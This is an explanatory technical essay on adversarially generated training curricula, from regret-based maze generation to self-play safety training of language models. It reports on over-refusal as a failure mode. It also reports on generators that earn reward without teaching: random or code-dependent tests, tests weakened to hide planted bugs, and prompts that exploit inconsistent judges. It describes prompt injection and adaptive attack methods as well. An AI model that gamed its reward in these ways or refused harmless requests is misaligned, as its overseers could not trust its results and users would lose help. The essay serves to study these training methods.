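# Adversarially generated curricula for alignment training and their failure modes

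## How a generator comes to choose a model's training data

In adversarial curriculum training, one program, the generator, chooses the situations that an AI system, the learner, trains on. The generator earns reward when the learner does badly in them. As the learner improves, it stops failing in the old situations and the generator moves on to new ones, and this changing mix of situations is the curriculum. The method comes from reinforcement learning, where a learner improves by trial and error under a numerical reward, and early experiments used mazes and simulated physics. Developers of language models now use related methods to train models to refuse harmful requests and to ignore instructions that an outsider has planted in a web page or an email.

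People who write or collect ordinary training data decide what goes into it. With an adversarial generator, the developer sets only the space of possible situations and the generator's reward, and the data follows from those two choices and the learner's mistakes. This accounts for most of the method's appeal and most of the worries about it.

### The terms, in a maze and in a prompt

*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compares an environment with some details left open to a level editor. In a maze, the rules of movement are fixed, but the positions of the walls, start and goal are left open. Each finished layout is a level. The same terms apply to language models, with a prompt in place of the layout.

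| Term | Meaning | In a maze | With a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | One fully specified training situation | One layout of walls, start and goal | One request, with any documents the model has to read |
| Policy | The learner's rule for choosing an action from what it has observed | How likely the agent is to turn left at each junction | How likely the model is to give each possible answer |
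| Return | The total reward the learner earns on a level | A point for reaching the goal, less a little for each step | The score a judge gives the answer |
| Regret | The best achievable return minus the learner's return | The best route earns 0.9 and the learner earns 0.3, so regret is 0.6 | The best answer would score 1 and the model's answer scores 0, so regret is 1 |
| Domain randomisation | Training on levels from a fixed distribution | Walls on random squares | Requests drawn at random from a fixed file |
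| Equilibrium | A state in which neither side gains by changing its own policy alone | No other choice of layouts raises the regret, and no other way of walking lowers it | No rewording draws a worse answer, and no change in answering earns a better score |

A judge is a model that supplies the reward by scoring answers or picking the better of two. Maze tasks don't need a judge, because a few lines of code can check whether the agent has reached the goal.

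Regret needs a closer look. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, write the regret of a policy π on a level θ as

Regret_θ(π) = U_θ(π*_θ) − U_θ(π)

where U_θ is the expected return on that level, with later rewards usually counting for a little less than earlier ones, and π*_θ is the best policy for that level. Regret cannot fall below zero. It equals zero whenever the learner does as well as anyone could, and that includes a maze whose goal sits behind an unbroken wall, where the best possible return is as poor as the learner's. Hence the preference for regret over the simpler scheme of rewarding the generator for low returns, under which a sealed maze is the perfect level. The trouble is that π*_θ is the very thing training is supposed to find, so nobody has it for a fresh level. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning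 in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes exact regret as intractable in complex environments for this reason, and practical methods estimate it.

Domain randomisation is a limiting case of the same scheme. Beukman and colleagues treat it as a generator that receives the same reward for every level, so nothing pushes it towards any particular level.

### The training loop

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes the loop that later work builds on. The maze version works like this.

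1. The generator builds a level. It places the learner's starting square, then the goal, then one obstacle at a time.
2. The learner tries the maze several times, seeing only part of the grid. A second agent, the antagonist, tries the same maze.
3. The training program subtracts the learner's average return from the antagonist's best return. The difference is its estimate of regret.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts all three policies: the learner's towards lower regret, the antagonist's and the generator's towards higher regret.
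5. The generator builds the next maze with its adjusted policy, and the cycle repeats until the policies settle or the computing budget runs out.

The antagonist stands in for the best policy, which is unknown. If a maze has no solution, both agents score zero and the generator gets no reward. Jiang (2023) points out in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* that no agent can beat the best policy, so the regret estimate, which is the gap between the two agents' expected returns, is never larger than the true regret. It can be much smaller, because the generator also gets no reward for a solvable maze that neither agent can solve yet.

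Generating prompts follows the same steps in the same order, but with different components. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), each round starts from a seed request that is either harmful or harmless. A language model acting as the generator rewrites the seed so that a harmful request looks innocent or a harmless one looks suspicious. The same model, acting as the learner, then answers the rewritten prompt. A judge decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The learner is rewarded for avoiding harmful answers, refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. The generator's reward on each of these counts is the negative of the learner's.

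The harmless seeds are essential because a learner trained only on harmful prompts could earn full marks by refusing everything, which would leave developers with a model prone to over-refusal, the refusing of harmless requests. The language-model work also differs from the maze recipe in having no antagonist. It rewards the generator for low scores, without comparing them to what a better learner could have done.

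In both versions, the data and the learner shape each other. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes how the current curriculum determines the experience that updates the learner, while the learner's behaviour supplies the returns and scores used to produce the next curriculum. Under domain randomisation, a developer can describe the training distribution before training starts, but with an adaptive generator the distribution depends on the history of the run, so developers need a record of the levels to know what shaped the finished model.

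### Why developers want a generator

One argument for using a generator is that developers cannot anticipate every rare situation a model should train on. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns in simulation to pick objects out of a warehouse bin. Its developers can easily specify where objects might lie, but they cannot list every awkward heap that will matter. Placing objects at random is a poor substitute because it rarely produces structured arrangements. For example, blocks scattered at random over a grid almost never form a proper maze.

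Language models face a far larger space of situations. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company withdrew after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but missed that one. The paper attributes such oversights to the expense of writing test cases by hand, which limits their number and variety. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a report on the company's attack-writing model of that name, similarly says that human testers find valuable examples of successful attacks but cannot supply the volume and variety that training needs.

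Fixed sets of attacks also become less useful over time. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on a fixed dataset leaves a model open to attacks missing from the dataset. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on OpenAI's model, says that models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in a limited set and stay vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

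*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed attacks with adaptive ones, in which attackers can watch the outcome and revise. It studies prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material an AI agent reads while it works on a user's task. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, the most successful fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for adaptive attacks. The choice of cases probably accounts for some of this gap, because the fixed attacks were tested on 420 cases, while the adaptive ones, which take far more resources to run, were tested on a subset of 40 vulnerable cases. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks do seem to succeed more often, but the size of the gap seems unreliable.

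### What "values" and "compliance" mean as measurements

In these experiments, a model's "values" are the goal a trained agent pursues when two goals require different behaviour, with no claim about its inner life. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses a mouse in a maze. The true goal is to reach the cheese, but in most training layouts the cheese is in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" works as a proxy goal, an unintended goal that earns nearly the same reward. Return doesn't distinguish a cheese-seeking policy from a corner-seeking one on those layouts, so experimenters move the cheese. If the mouse runs efficiently to the empty corner, it has kept its skill but learned the wrong goal, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. The test is behavioural, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues say only that the policy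 behaves *as if* it pursued the proxy.

Compliance, for a language model, means refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones. Measuring it takes at least two numbers: the attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial prompts that draw a harmful answer, and the over-refusal rate. Either number alone is easy to game, since a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that a model can appear safer by refusing more or by becoming less capable. Agents that handle email or files must also complete the user's task. He and colleagues count a defence as a failure if it blocks the planted instruction but drops that task.

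The two kinds of measurement are not equally trustworthy. In the maze, code checks the position of the cheese, whereas a compliance score is usually a judge's opinion. Paulus and colleagues list the weaknesses of judges that score answers one at a time: there is no ground truth to check the scores against, safety violations are partly subjective, and the scores are inconsistent across contexts. They prefer to have the judge compare two answers, which models do more reliably. Perez and colleagues worry more about kinds of harm that the judge fails to recognise, because these are never counted as failures. A generator rewarded by such a judge would get no reward for finding such harms.

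### From mazes to language models

Dennis and colleagues named the maze method unsupervised environment design in 2020, taking the idea of minimising worst-case regret from Leonard Savage's 1951 work on decision theory. Jiang's thesis collects the next steps, in which the generator stores high-regret levels and replays or edits them instead of building every level from scratch. Work on language models began separately. In 2022, Perez and colleagues had one model write questions for another while a classifier flagged offensive replies, but they were looking for faults and did not train the second model on the results. The clearest link between the two lines of work is *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (2024), whose "creator" rewrites prompts to approximate regret maximisation. Liu and colleagues, and then Paulus and colleagues, trained attacker and defender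 together in 2025, and OpenAI did so at production scale in 2026. There is a direct connection to the maze research in Natasha Jaques, who co-wrote both the 2020 paper and the work of Liu and colleagues. Other work seems to have reached similar methods by a different route, since Wallace and colleagues place their system in a line that includes the adversarial training of image classifiers and earlier automated attacks on language models.

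### What the evidence has to settle

A generator's reward does not directly measure whether the learner ends up with the right goal or refuses when it should. That outcome depends on whether the learner can solve the levels at all, because it learns nothing from a maze with no route to the exit or a prompt for which the judge marks down every possible answer.

The training data also depends on what the generator leaves out. A generator rewarded for causing failures tends to return to a failure it has already found. In an extreme case, Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to write questions. Its questions drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, against 3.7% for questions from a model without such training, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". A learner trained on those questions would get a lot of practice with one idea.

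The learned behaviour also may not hold in situations the generator never produced. A maze agent might be given a maze designed by a person, and a deployed model has to handle whatever its users write and whatever their documents contain.

Proofs about these methods mostly describe where training would end. Dennis and colleagues prove that if training reaches an equilibrium in which the generator and antagonist jointly play their best response, the learner's policy minimises the worst regret that any level can produce. They also acknowledge that training several agents together may never converge. Mediratta and colleagues show that such training is hard in practice because, in one maze environment, the generator must set more than 169 parameters before it receives any reward. Liu and colleagues prove that at equilibrium the defender's answer to any prompt is safe, but they define "safe" as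 a score of zero or above from the reward model. A harmful answer still counts as safe if the reward model mistakenly gives it such a score.

Controlled experiments can change the generator and keep everything else fixed. Dennis and colleagues, for instance, removed the antagonist but kept the same design for the generator and learner, which isolates the effect of rewarding regret. In a small maze, the experimenter also knows the true goal and can put the cheese anywhere. But these experiments are small. The language models that Paulus and colleagues trained have seven and eight billion parameters, and a result at that size may not carry over to a much larger model with tools and long tasks.

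Developers' reports cover the systems people use, but they seldom isolate the cause of an improvement. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which trained on GPT-Red's attacks, had six times fewer failures on the company's hardest benchmark of direct prompt injection than its best production model of four months earlier. Successive products differ in many ways besides the generator, so the figure is good evidence that the newer model resists direct prompt injection better, but much weaker evidence about what caused the improvement.

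## Theory: unsolvable levels and the move from minimax to regret

A generator rewarded only for the learner's low returns follows the minimax objective. Most work on environment design has since moved to regret, which keeps the generator away from levels that no policy could solve. Regret doesn't help with levels that the learner could solve only with information it can't get, and later theoretical work has tried to fix this.

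### The two objectives

Under the minimax objective, the generator looks for the level where the learner's return is lowest, while the learner tries to raise that lowest return:

max_π min_θ U_θ(π)

Under minimax regret, the generator looks for the level with the highest regret, while the learner tries to bring that regret down:

min_π max_θ [ U_θ(π*_θ) − U_θ(π) ]

The square brackets hold the regret formula given earlier, in which U_θ is the return on level θ.

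Both rules come from the theory of decisions under ignorance, in which a person knows what might happen but can't assign probabilities to it. Dennis and colleagues trace the minimax objective to the statistician Abraham Wald, who recommended the option with the best worst case, and minimax regret to Savage. Domain randomisation goes back to Laplace's "principle of insufficient reason", which treats every possibility as equally likely.

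Their paper includes two small games in which these rules select different policies. In one game, a cautious policy earns 0 on both of two levels, and a bolder policy earns 100 on one level and −1 on the other. Wald's rule selects the cautious policy because its worst result is 0 rather than −1. Savage's rule selects the bolder policy because its regret never exceeds 1, while the cautious policy's regret reaches 100. If the levels were prompts, the cautious policy would resemble a model that refuses everything.

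The other game has five levels. A steady policy earns 75 on every level, while each of the other five policies earns 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one. Those five average 80, so choosing by the average selects a policy that is certain to fail on one level. The steady policy's regret is 25 on every level, while each of the others has a regret of 100 on the level it fails, so minimax regret selects the steady policy.

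### One set of levels, two generators

The difference matters more when a generator chooses what to train on next. Suppose it can choose among three mazes.

| Level | Best return | Learner's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: hard but solvable | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C: easy | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A minimax generator picks A, where the learner's return is lowest. The learner learns nothing from it, because every route through a sealed maze earns 0, so the rewards give no reason to favour one action over another. If the learner mastered B and C, its return on A would still be 0 and the generator would still pick A. As long as A is on the list, the objective doesn't measure skill, because the worst-case return is 0 for both a perfect maze solver and a learner that has never reached a goal.

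A generator that maximizes regret picks B. If practice raises the learner's return on B to 0.95, its regret there falls to 0.05. This is below its regret of 0.1 on C, so the generator switches to C without anyone scheduling the change.

Regret also tends to favour easy levels over hard ones. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) describes the favoured levels as the simplest ones that the learner can't yet solve optimally. Dennis and colleagues explain this preference by the bonus that many tasks give for speed. In their mazes, reaching the goal earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), and failing earns 0. Suppose the learner is allowed 250 steps and fails two mazes, one with a 25-step route and one with a 200-step route. The best possible return is 0.91 on the short maze and 0.28 on the long one. Since the learner earned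 0 on both, those are also the regrets, and the generator scores higher with the short maze. The preference disappears without a speed bonus. When a judge passes or fails each answer, the regret is 1 on every prompt that the learner fails but could have passed, however hard the prompt is.

### The same levels as prompts

For a language model, A could be a request on which the judge fails every answer, perhaps because it marks each helpful answer as harmful and each refusal as over-refusal. B could be a disguised harmful request that usually fools the model, and C an openly harmful request that the model nearly always refuses. A minimax generator would write more requests like A, which would give it a high success rate without making the learner safer. The self-play method of Liu, Jiang and colleagues has no antagonist, so its reward alone doesn't steer the generator away from such requests.

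A regret generator gets no reward from A as long as the judge fails every answer. Suppose the judge mistakenly gives full marks to one oddly worded reply. The best return on A and the regret both become 1, which makes A the most rewarding of the three levels for the generator. The generator would then keep sending the learner back to A until the learner picked up the odd wording. Regret screens out unsolvable prompts, but it is calculated from the judge's scores and so can't correct the judge's mistakes.

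### What an equilibrium guarantees

To prove their equilibrium result, Dennis and colleagues treat the generator and antagonist, which jointly play their best response, as one player that chooses both a level and how the antagonist plays it. This player's reward is the learner's regret, so its game against the learner is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. The minimax theorem for such games then implies that the learner has a minimax regret policy.

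The learner gets a ceiling on its regret. Let W be the lowest worst-case regret that any single policy can achieve. At the equilibrium,

Regret_θ(π) ≤ W for every level θ.

The ceiling on regret applies to each level separately, including levels the generator never built, so a layout that appears once in a million levels counts as much as a common one. It limits regret rather than return, so a learner can stay under it while earning 0 on level A.

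If W is 0, the learner plays every level as well as possible. If W is above 0, the ceiling may allow some failures, but Dennis and colleagues give two conditions that together rule out failure on solvable levels. First, outcomes must split into successes and failures, with a gap between the worst success and the best failure that is wider than the spread of rewards within either group. Second, there must be a single policy that succeeds wherever success is possible. That policy's regret comes only from the spread within a group, so it is always smaller than the gap. A policy that fails a solvable level has a regret at least as large as the gap, so a minimax regret policy succeeds on every solvable level. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) still presents this as the guarantee behind the method.

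The theorem's reward conditions are strict enough to exclude Dennis and colleagues' own mazes. Success there earns anywhere from 0.1 to nearly 1, and failure earns 0, so the spread among successes is about 0.9, while the gap between failure and the lowest-scoring success is only 0.1. The spread comes from a speed bonus, which leads the generator to start with short routes but also means that failing a long maze adds little regret. A learner that never solves the 200-step maze has a regret of just 0.28 there, which a ceiling of 0.3 would allow. A judge that only passes or fails answers meets the reward conditions, but it gives the generator no incentive to favor easy prompts.

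Dennis and colleagues also prove a weaker result for the case where the generator and antagonist each play their own best response without coordinating. At equilibrium, the learner does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The learner could always copy the antagonist, so the antagonist can't do better overall, and if it did better on any particular level, the generator would already have switched to that level. This guarantee is useful only if the antagonist is good, because two agents that both fail every hard maze also satisfy it.

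Training will probably stop short of an exact equilibrium, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the learner's worst-case regret can still be bounded. If the learner is within ε of its best response and the generator is within δ of its own, the learner's worst-case regret is at most ε + δ above the minimum, W. Their proof assumes a finite number of levels and a learner that can see which level it is in. Such a learner can follow the best policy for each level, so W is 0. But the learner in Dennis and colleagues' mazes sees only a small patch of the grid, and W can be large when a learner can't tell which level it is in.

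### Two mazes that look identical

Beukman and colleagues make this point with a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a choice between left and right. The goal is at the end of the left arm in one maze and the right arm in the other, and the learner can't see which maze it is in. The correct choice earns 1 and the wrong choice earns −1. A policy designed for only one maze would always turn the correct way, so the best return on each is 1, but the learner has to use the same policy for both.

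| Learner's policy | Regret if the goal is on the left | Regret if the goal is on the right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always turn left | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Always turn right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Toss a coin | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Tossing a coin is the best the learner can do. Its expected return is 0 on each maze, which leaves a regret of 1 on each. This regret is called irreducible because training can't lower it on both mazes at once. A sealed maze produces no regret because no policy could do better there, but a T-maze does because regret compares the learner with a policy that has information the learner lacks.

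Beukman and colleagues then let the generator build ordinary mazes too, with a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing. A learner that fails every ordinary maze has a regret of 0.9, less than the 1 it has on T-mazes. The generator therefore maximises regret by building only T-mazes, half with the goal on the left and half with it on the right. If it favoured one side, the learner could lower its average regret by turning that way more often. The learner stops practising ordinary mazes, although it could have learned to solve them all. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

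All of this is consistent with the equilibrium result, since W is 1 and the learner's regret is at most 1 on every level. A learner that tosses a coin in T-mazes has a worst-case regret of 1 whether it solves every ordinary maze or walks into walls in all of them, so the two policies are equally good under the objective. According to Beukman and colleagues, chance and the network's starting weights typically determine which kind of policy training produces.

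Irreducible regret can cause problems even when it is fairly small. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) describe a level where returns range from 0 to 1 but the learner can't get past 0.7, which leaves a regret of 0.3. A generator that always chose the level with the highest regret would stop choosing the other levels once their regret fell below 0.3. It might never choose the 200-step maze, which has a regret of 0.28.

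Prompts can have the same structure. A nurse and a person planning to hurt someone might send the learner the same question about a medicine, with only the judge knowing who sent which. The judge gives 1 for answering the nurse or refusing the other person, and −1 for refusing the nurse or answering the other person. The learner sees identical text, so the arithmetic is the same as in the T-maze. A regret generator would keep producing such pairs, and the learner wouldn't practise on clearer requests. More training can't fix this. The developer would have to give the learner more context, or have the judge score answers only on what the learner could have known.

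It isn't clear how often regret stagnation happens in practice. Beukman and colleagues built irreducible regret into their experiments, and they acknowledge that it hadn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy could often do well on every level. Another is that the usual estimates of regret are imperfect, which makes the generator less likely to keep choosing levels like the T-mazes. Better estimates could therefore make the problem worse.

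### Repeating the game on the remaining levels

Beukman and colleagues' fix is to keep the regret game but play it several times, on a shrinking set of levels. They call the resulting policy *Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret*. T-mazes and ordinary mazes illustrate the procedure.

1. The generator and learner play the usual regret game until they reach an equilibrium. The generator samples T-mazes, and the learner settles on tossing a coin.
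2. The training program freezes the learner's behaviour in every sequence of observations and actions that could arise on the sampled levels. From now on, the learner has to toss a coin whenever it finds itself in a T-maze.
3. The program removes the sampled levels from the generator's options.
4. The two sides play the regret game again on the remaining levels, and the learner may change only the behaviour that the program hasn't frozen. The generator now has to build ordinary mazes, and the learner can bring its regret there down from 0.9 to 0.
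5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until the generator has sampled every level.

If each round reaches an equilibrium, the learner keeps its minimax regret guarantee, so its regret never exceeds W on any level. Its regret on levels from earlier rounds stays the same. On levels the generator hasn't yet sampled, the learner's worst regret can fall but can't rise, because the learner can always keep its old policy.

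The word "Bayesian" refers to another result in the paper. In every situation it can reach, the finished policy acts like a player who has a belief about which level it is in, updates that belief by Bayes' rule as it sees more, and chooses the best action given that belief.

The procedure doesn't guarantee the lowest possible regret on the later levels, because the frozen behaviour can prevent the learner from reaching it. Suppose some of the ordinary mazes open with a corridor just like the one in the T-maze. At the end of that corridor, the learner still has to turn left or right with equal probability, even if left is correct in all of those mazes.

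Beukman and colleagues show that two simpler alternatives to freezing behaviour fail. One is to look for a policy that, at every point in an episode, has minimax regret over the levels that fit what the learner has seen so far. Such a policy may not exist. For example, two levels might look the same until after the first move but need opposite first moves. Once the learner can tell them apart, each level requires it to have made a different first move, but it had to choose before it could distinguish them.

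The other simple repair is to recompute regret from the learner's current position, but the paper gives a counterexample. The learner must bet $100 on which of two levels it is in, after receiving a clue that is right 99% of the time. If it trusts the clue, it wins $98 on average. A learner that knew the level would win $100, so trusting the clue has a regret of $2. If the learner instead applies minimax regret only after seeing the clue, it tosses a coin, because both levels are still possible and the rule ignores how probable they are. Its regret over the whole game is then $100. The frozen procedure avoids this mistake because it changes only behaviour that never came up in earlier rounds.

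### Why nobody samples every level

The final step, repeating until the generator has sampled every level, is impractical. A round may remove only a few levels, and in the worst case there are as many rounds as levels. In the grid that Dennis and colleagues use, the start and goal alone can be arranged in 169 × 168 = 28,392 ways, and adding one wall raises the number of layouts above 4.7 million. Each round also requires training to reach an equilibrium, which may never happen and is hard to recognise if it does.

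Beukman and colleagues describe the full procedure as "infeasible and excessive". ReMiDi, the version they run on mazes and simulated robots, uses two to four rounds and moves to the next round after a fixed amount of training. In theory the guarantees hold after each completed round, so a developer who stops after four keeps everything gained up to then. Levels that the generator never sampled get no further improvement. If the first rounds deal with the levels where regret is irreducible, most of the benefit may come early.

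If someone tried this with a language model, freezing behaviour would probably be harder than choosing the number of rounds. The training program has to determine whether a given sequence of observations could have arisen on an earlier level. In a deterministic maze, it can check by replaying the learner's actions on that level. For less predictable settings, Beukman and colleagues suggest training a model to estimate which sequences are likely. Conversations are far less predictable than mazes, and it isn't practical to list all prompts and remove the old ones. Two prompts that differ by a comma also count as different sequences, although a developer would want the program to treat them as the same.

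### Newer work on reaching an equilibrium

All these guarantees require training to reach or come close to an equilibrium. Monette and colleagues argue that this is unlikely when both sides are neural networks. Dennis and colleagues' analysis assumes a finite set of deterministic policies, whereas a network's policy is stochastic during training and changes continuously with its weights. Small weight changes can lead either side to a local optimum far from its best response, and the minimax theorem no longer applies.

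Their solution is to replace the network that builds levels with a list of probabilities, one for each level in a fixed set. The generator adjusts these probabilities to maximise

Σ y_i s_i + αH(y)

where y_i is the probability of level i and s_i is the level's score, such as the learner's regret there. H(y) is the entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more even, and α sets how much evenness counts. The entropy term gives the generator's problem a single peak, so it can reliably find its best response, and the generator learns much faster than the learner, which keeps that response up to date. Monette and colleagues prove that, at some point during such a run, the learner's policy gets as close as desired to a state where neither side can gain by a small adjustment. They describe this as the first convergence guarantee for unsupervised environment design.

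The result doesn't establish the ceiling W, because a very different policy might still do much better. The proof also covers only the levels in the fixed set, but in most of their experiments Monette and colleagues swap new levels into the set during training. All of their experiments also use a reinforcement-learning algorithm that the proof doesn't cover.

The convergence proof also doesn't determine which objective to use, since it holds when the score is the negative of the learner's return. With the entropy term, the generator's best response gives each level a probability proportional to e^(s/α). For the three mazes at α = 0.5, a regret generator would sample the unsolvable maze A 14% of the time, B 69% and C 17%. A minimax generator would sample A 54% of the time, B 37% and C 9%. If the learner then mastered B and C, the minimax generator would raise A's share to 79%, so more training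 would be wasted as the learner improved. The regret generator would sample all three equally, because no level would have any regret left.

The entropy term also reduces regret stagnation, because ordinary mazes keep some share of the training. Beukman and colleagues considered stronger entropy terms in 2024 and concluded that they might help but would not solve the main problem, which is that the generator spends too much time on levels where the learner has nothing left to learn.

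*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies regret to language models that write their own training tasks as computer programs. The model also writes a hint for each task. The learner attempts the task with and without the hint, and the difference between its average scores is the estimate of regret. The learner with the hint takes the place of the antagonist. If it scores badly even with the hint, as it would on a task like level A, the generator gets little or no reward. Under idealised assumptions, *SPADE* shows that the learner performs optimally without the hint on every valid task at any equilibrium in which neither side randomises.

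That would be a W of 0, which T-mazes rule out. If a hint revealed which arm held the goal, the learner without it could never catch up. Liu, Yu and colleagues describe their tasks as fully observed, meaning that the learner sees the whole state of the program, and they tell the model not to reveal the exact answer in the hint. Both choices should make such cases less common. The reward their system uses gives regret a weight of 0.4 and gives the other 0.6 to a term that favours tasks of medium difficulty.

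## Theory: how a generator can earn its reward without teaching

Developers usually can't calculate regret for a new maths problem or a newly planted software bug, so many systems reward the generator according to how often the learner succeeds. The reward is highest for tasks the learner solves some of the time. Calculating this reward takes little compute, but a generator can earn it with tasks that teach little or nothing.

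### Rewarding a middling success rate

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) defines the learnability of a level as p(1 − p), where p is the learner's chance of solving it, and uses it to choose levels for maze and robot-navigation agents. The factor p is how often the learner has a success to learn from, and 1 − p is how much room it has to improve. Their product is also the variance of a pass-or-fail result, so it is highest when the result is hardest to predict.

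Learnability is 0 for tasks that the learner always or never solves. Like the sealed maze, these tasks teach it nothing. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) explains that common training algorithms compare each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same task, so the learner gets no training signal when every attempt earns the same reward.

The training program doesn't know p and has to estimate it. Suppose the learner makes 8 attempts at each task and the generator's reward is s(1 − s), where s is the share of attempts that succeed. On average s equals p, but s² averages slightly more than p², because s varies by chance with a variance of p(1 − p)/8. The expected reward is therefore

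E[s(1 − s)] = p − p² − p(1 − p)/8 = (7/8) p(1 − p)

The reward peaks at 0.219 when p, the learner's success rate, is 0.5. At a success rate of 0.9 it is 0.079, a little over a third as much. The factor of 7/8 shrinks the reward for every task in the same proportion, so it doesn't change which tasks earn the most.

The case for p(1 − p) rests partly on a derivation by Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They analyse a very simple learner that chooses between two actions on each task. One action succeeds with a fixed probability and the other always fails, and practice on one task has no effect on the rest. The learner's expected progress towards the best policy from one round of practice is

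2ηp(1 − p/p\*)

where η is the learning rate and p\* is the highest success rate that any policy can reach on the task. If p\* is 1, progress is proportional to p(1 − p). Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the learner succeeds. Both p and p\* are 0.5, so expected progress is 0, while learnability is at its maximum of 0.25.

Tzannetos and colleagues have a version of their rule that includes p\*, but p\* is usually unknown, so they set it to 1 in their experiments. This means they assume an ideal policy would succeed on every task in their fixed pool. That is reasonable when the experimenters chose the pool, but much riskier when the tasks come from a generator that earns more reward for a coin toss than for a task the policy can learn from. Rutherford and colleagues restrict their method to deterministic tasks with two outcomes, which excludes coin tosses.

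### Why the best target can be about one in five

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, train one language model both to plant bugs in real software and to repair them. As the generator, the model submits a change that breaks the program, along with a script for running the tests and a second change that weakens the tests to hide the bug. As the learner, it sees which tests the generator removed or weakened and tries to write a repair that passes them all. The generator's reward is

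- −1 if the submission fails a set of automatic consistency checks;
- −0.8 if the learner repairs the bug in all of its attempts or in none;
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise.

The last line gives the generator more reward when the learner repairs a bug less often, but the generator gets −0.8 if all 8 attempts fail. When each attempt has a 5% chance of success, that happens 66% of the time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected reward for a valid bug is 1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸.

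| Learner's chance of success | Expected reward, bug-planting system | Expected reward, s(1 − s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.28 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | −0.62 | 0.08 |

Wei and colleagues put the best target success rate at around 0.2. The formula gives 0.26, but the curve is nearly flat there, so the difference hardly matters. The target also depends on the number of attempts. With 64 attempts instead of 8, the generator could aim for about 0.06, because it would be less likely that every attempt fails. So the target reflects how the reward is calculated, and it needn't be the difficulty at which the learner learns fastest.

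### Making success random

In an appendix, Wei and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable generator could hold the success rate at its target whatever the learner does. They call this generator the dominant challenger, after the game-theory term for a strategy that is best regardless of how the other side plays.

The simplest version is a test that ignores the learner's repair and passes at random 26% of the time. The generator then earns an average of 0.37 per task for as long as training runs. Because the learner gets both passes and failures, the training program still updates it, unlike in a sealed maze. But each update reinforces whatever was in the attempts that happened to pass, and these updates average out to zero.

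If a developer forbids random tests, the generator could calculate a pass or fail from the exact text of the learner's code, so that the same code always gets the same result but different attempts get different ones. If the developer also requires the original program to pass, the generator can add an exception for it. If the generator no longer controls the tests, Wei and colleagues argue that it could put the random failure in the program itself and scramble the rest of the code so that the learner can't find the fault. They concede that this version isn't strictly dominant, since the learner could make the program worse, although it has no reason to.

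Exact regret would give no reward for the purely random test, because even the best policy passes only 26% of the time. It would still reward the later versions. The original program passes every test, so a policy that reproduced it would always succeed, and the learner's regret would be 0.74. As in the T-maze, the learner lacks the information it needs to reduce that regret.

An inconsistent judge can create the same problem without any trick by the generator. If a judge approves the same borderline answer on half of its runs, the prompt has a success rate of 0.5 and the highest possible learnability. A generator rewarded for learnability would come to favor prompts on which the judge is inconsistent, and practice on them wouldn't improve the learner's answers.

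Averaging can also make a question's success rate look middling when it isn't. Some systems save computing time by training a second model to predict the success rate. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) considers a group of questions that this predictor can't tell apart. The learner always solves half of them and never solves the rest. The predictor gives every question a success rate of 0.5, which earns the top score, but none of them would produce an update.

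### Turning one dial

The other strategy in the appendix needs much less freedom. A tunnel-vision challenger finds one skill whose difficulty it can adjust and never tests anything else. Wei and colleagues give the example of long multiplication, where the generator lengthens the numbers until the learner succeeds at the target rate, then lengthens them again when the learner improves. In software, it could hide the same type of bug in increasingly confusing code.

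The generator could also chain several moderately hard tasks and require the learner to solve them all. If the learner solves each task 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes a chain of 13 tasks about 25% of the time. If practice raises its accuracy to 95%, the generator can lengthen the chain to 26 tasks, which brings the success rate back to about 26%.

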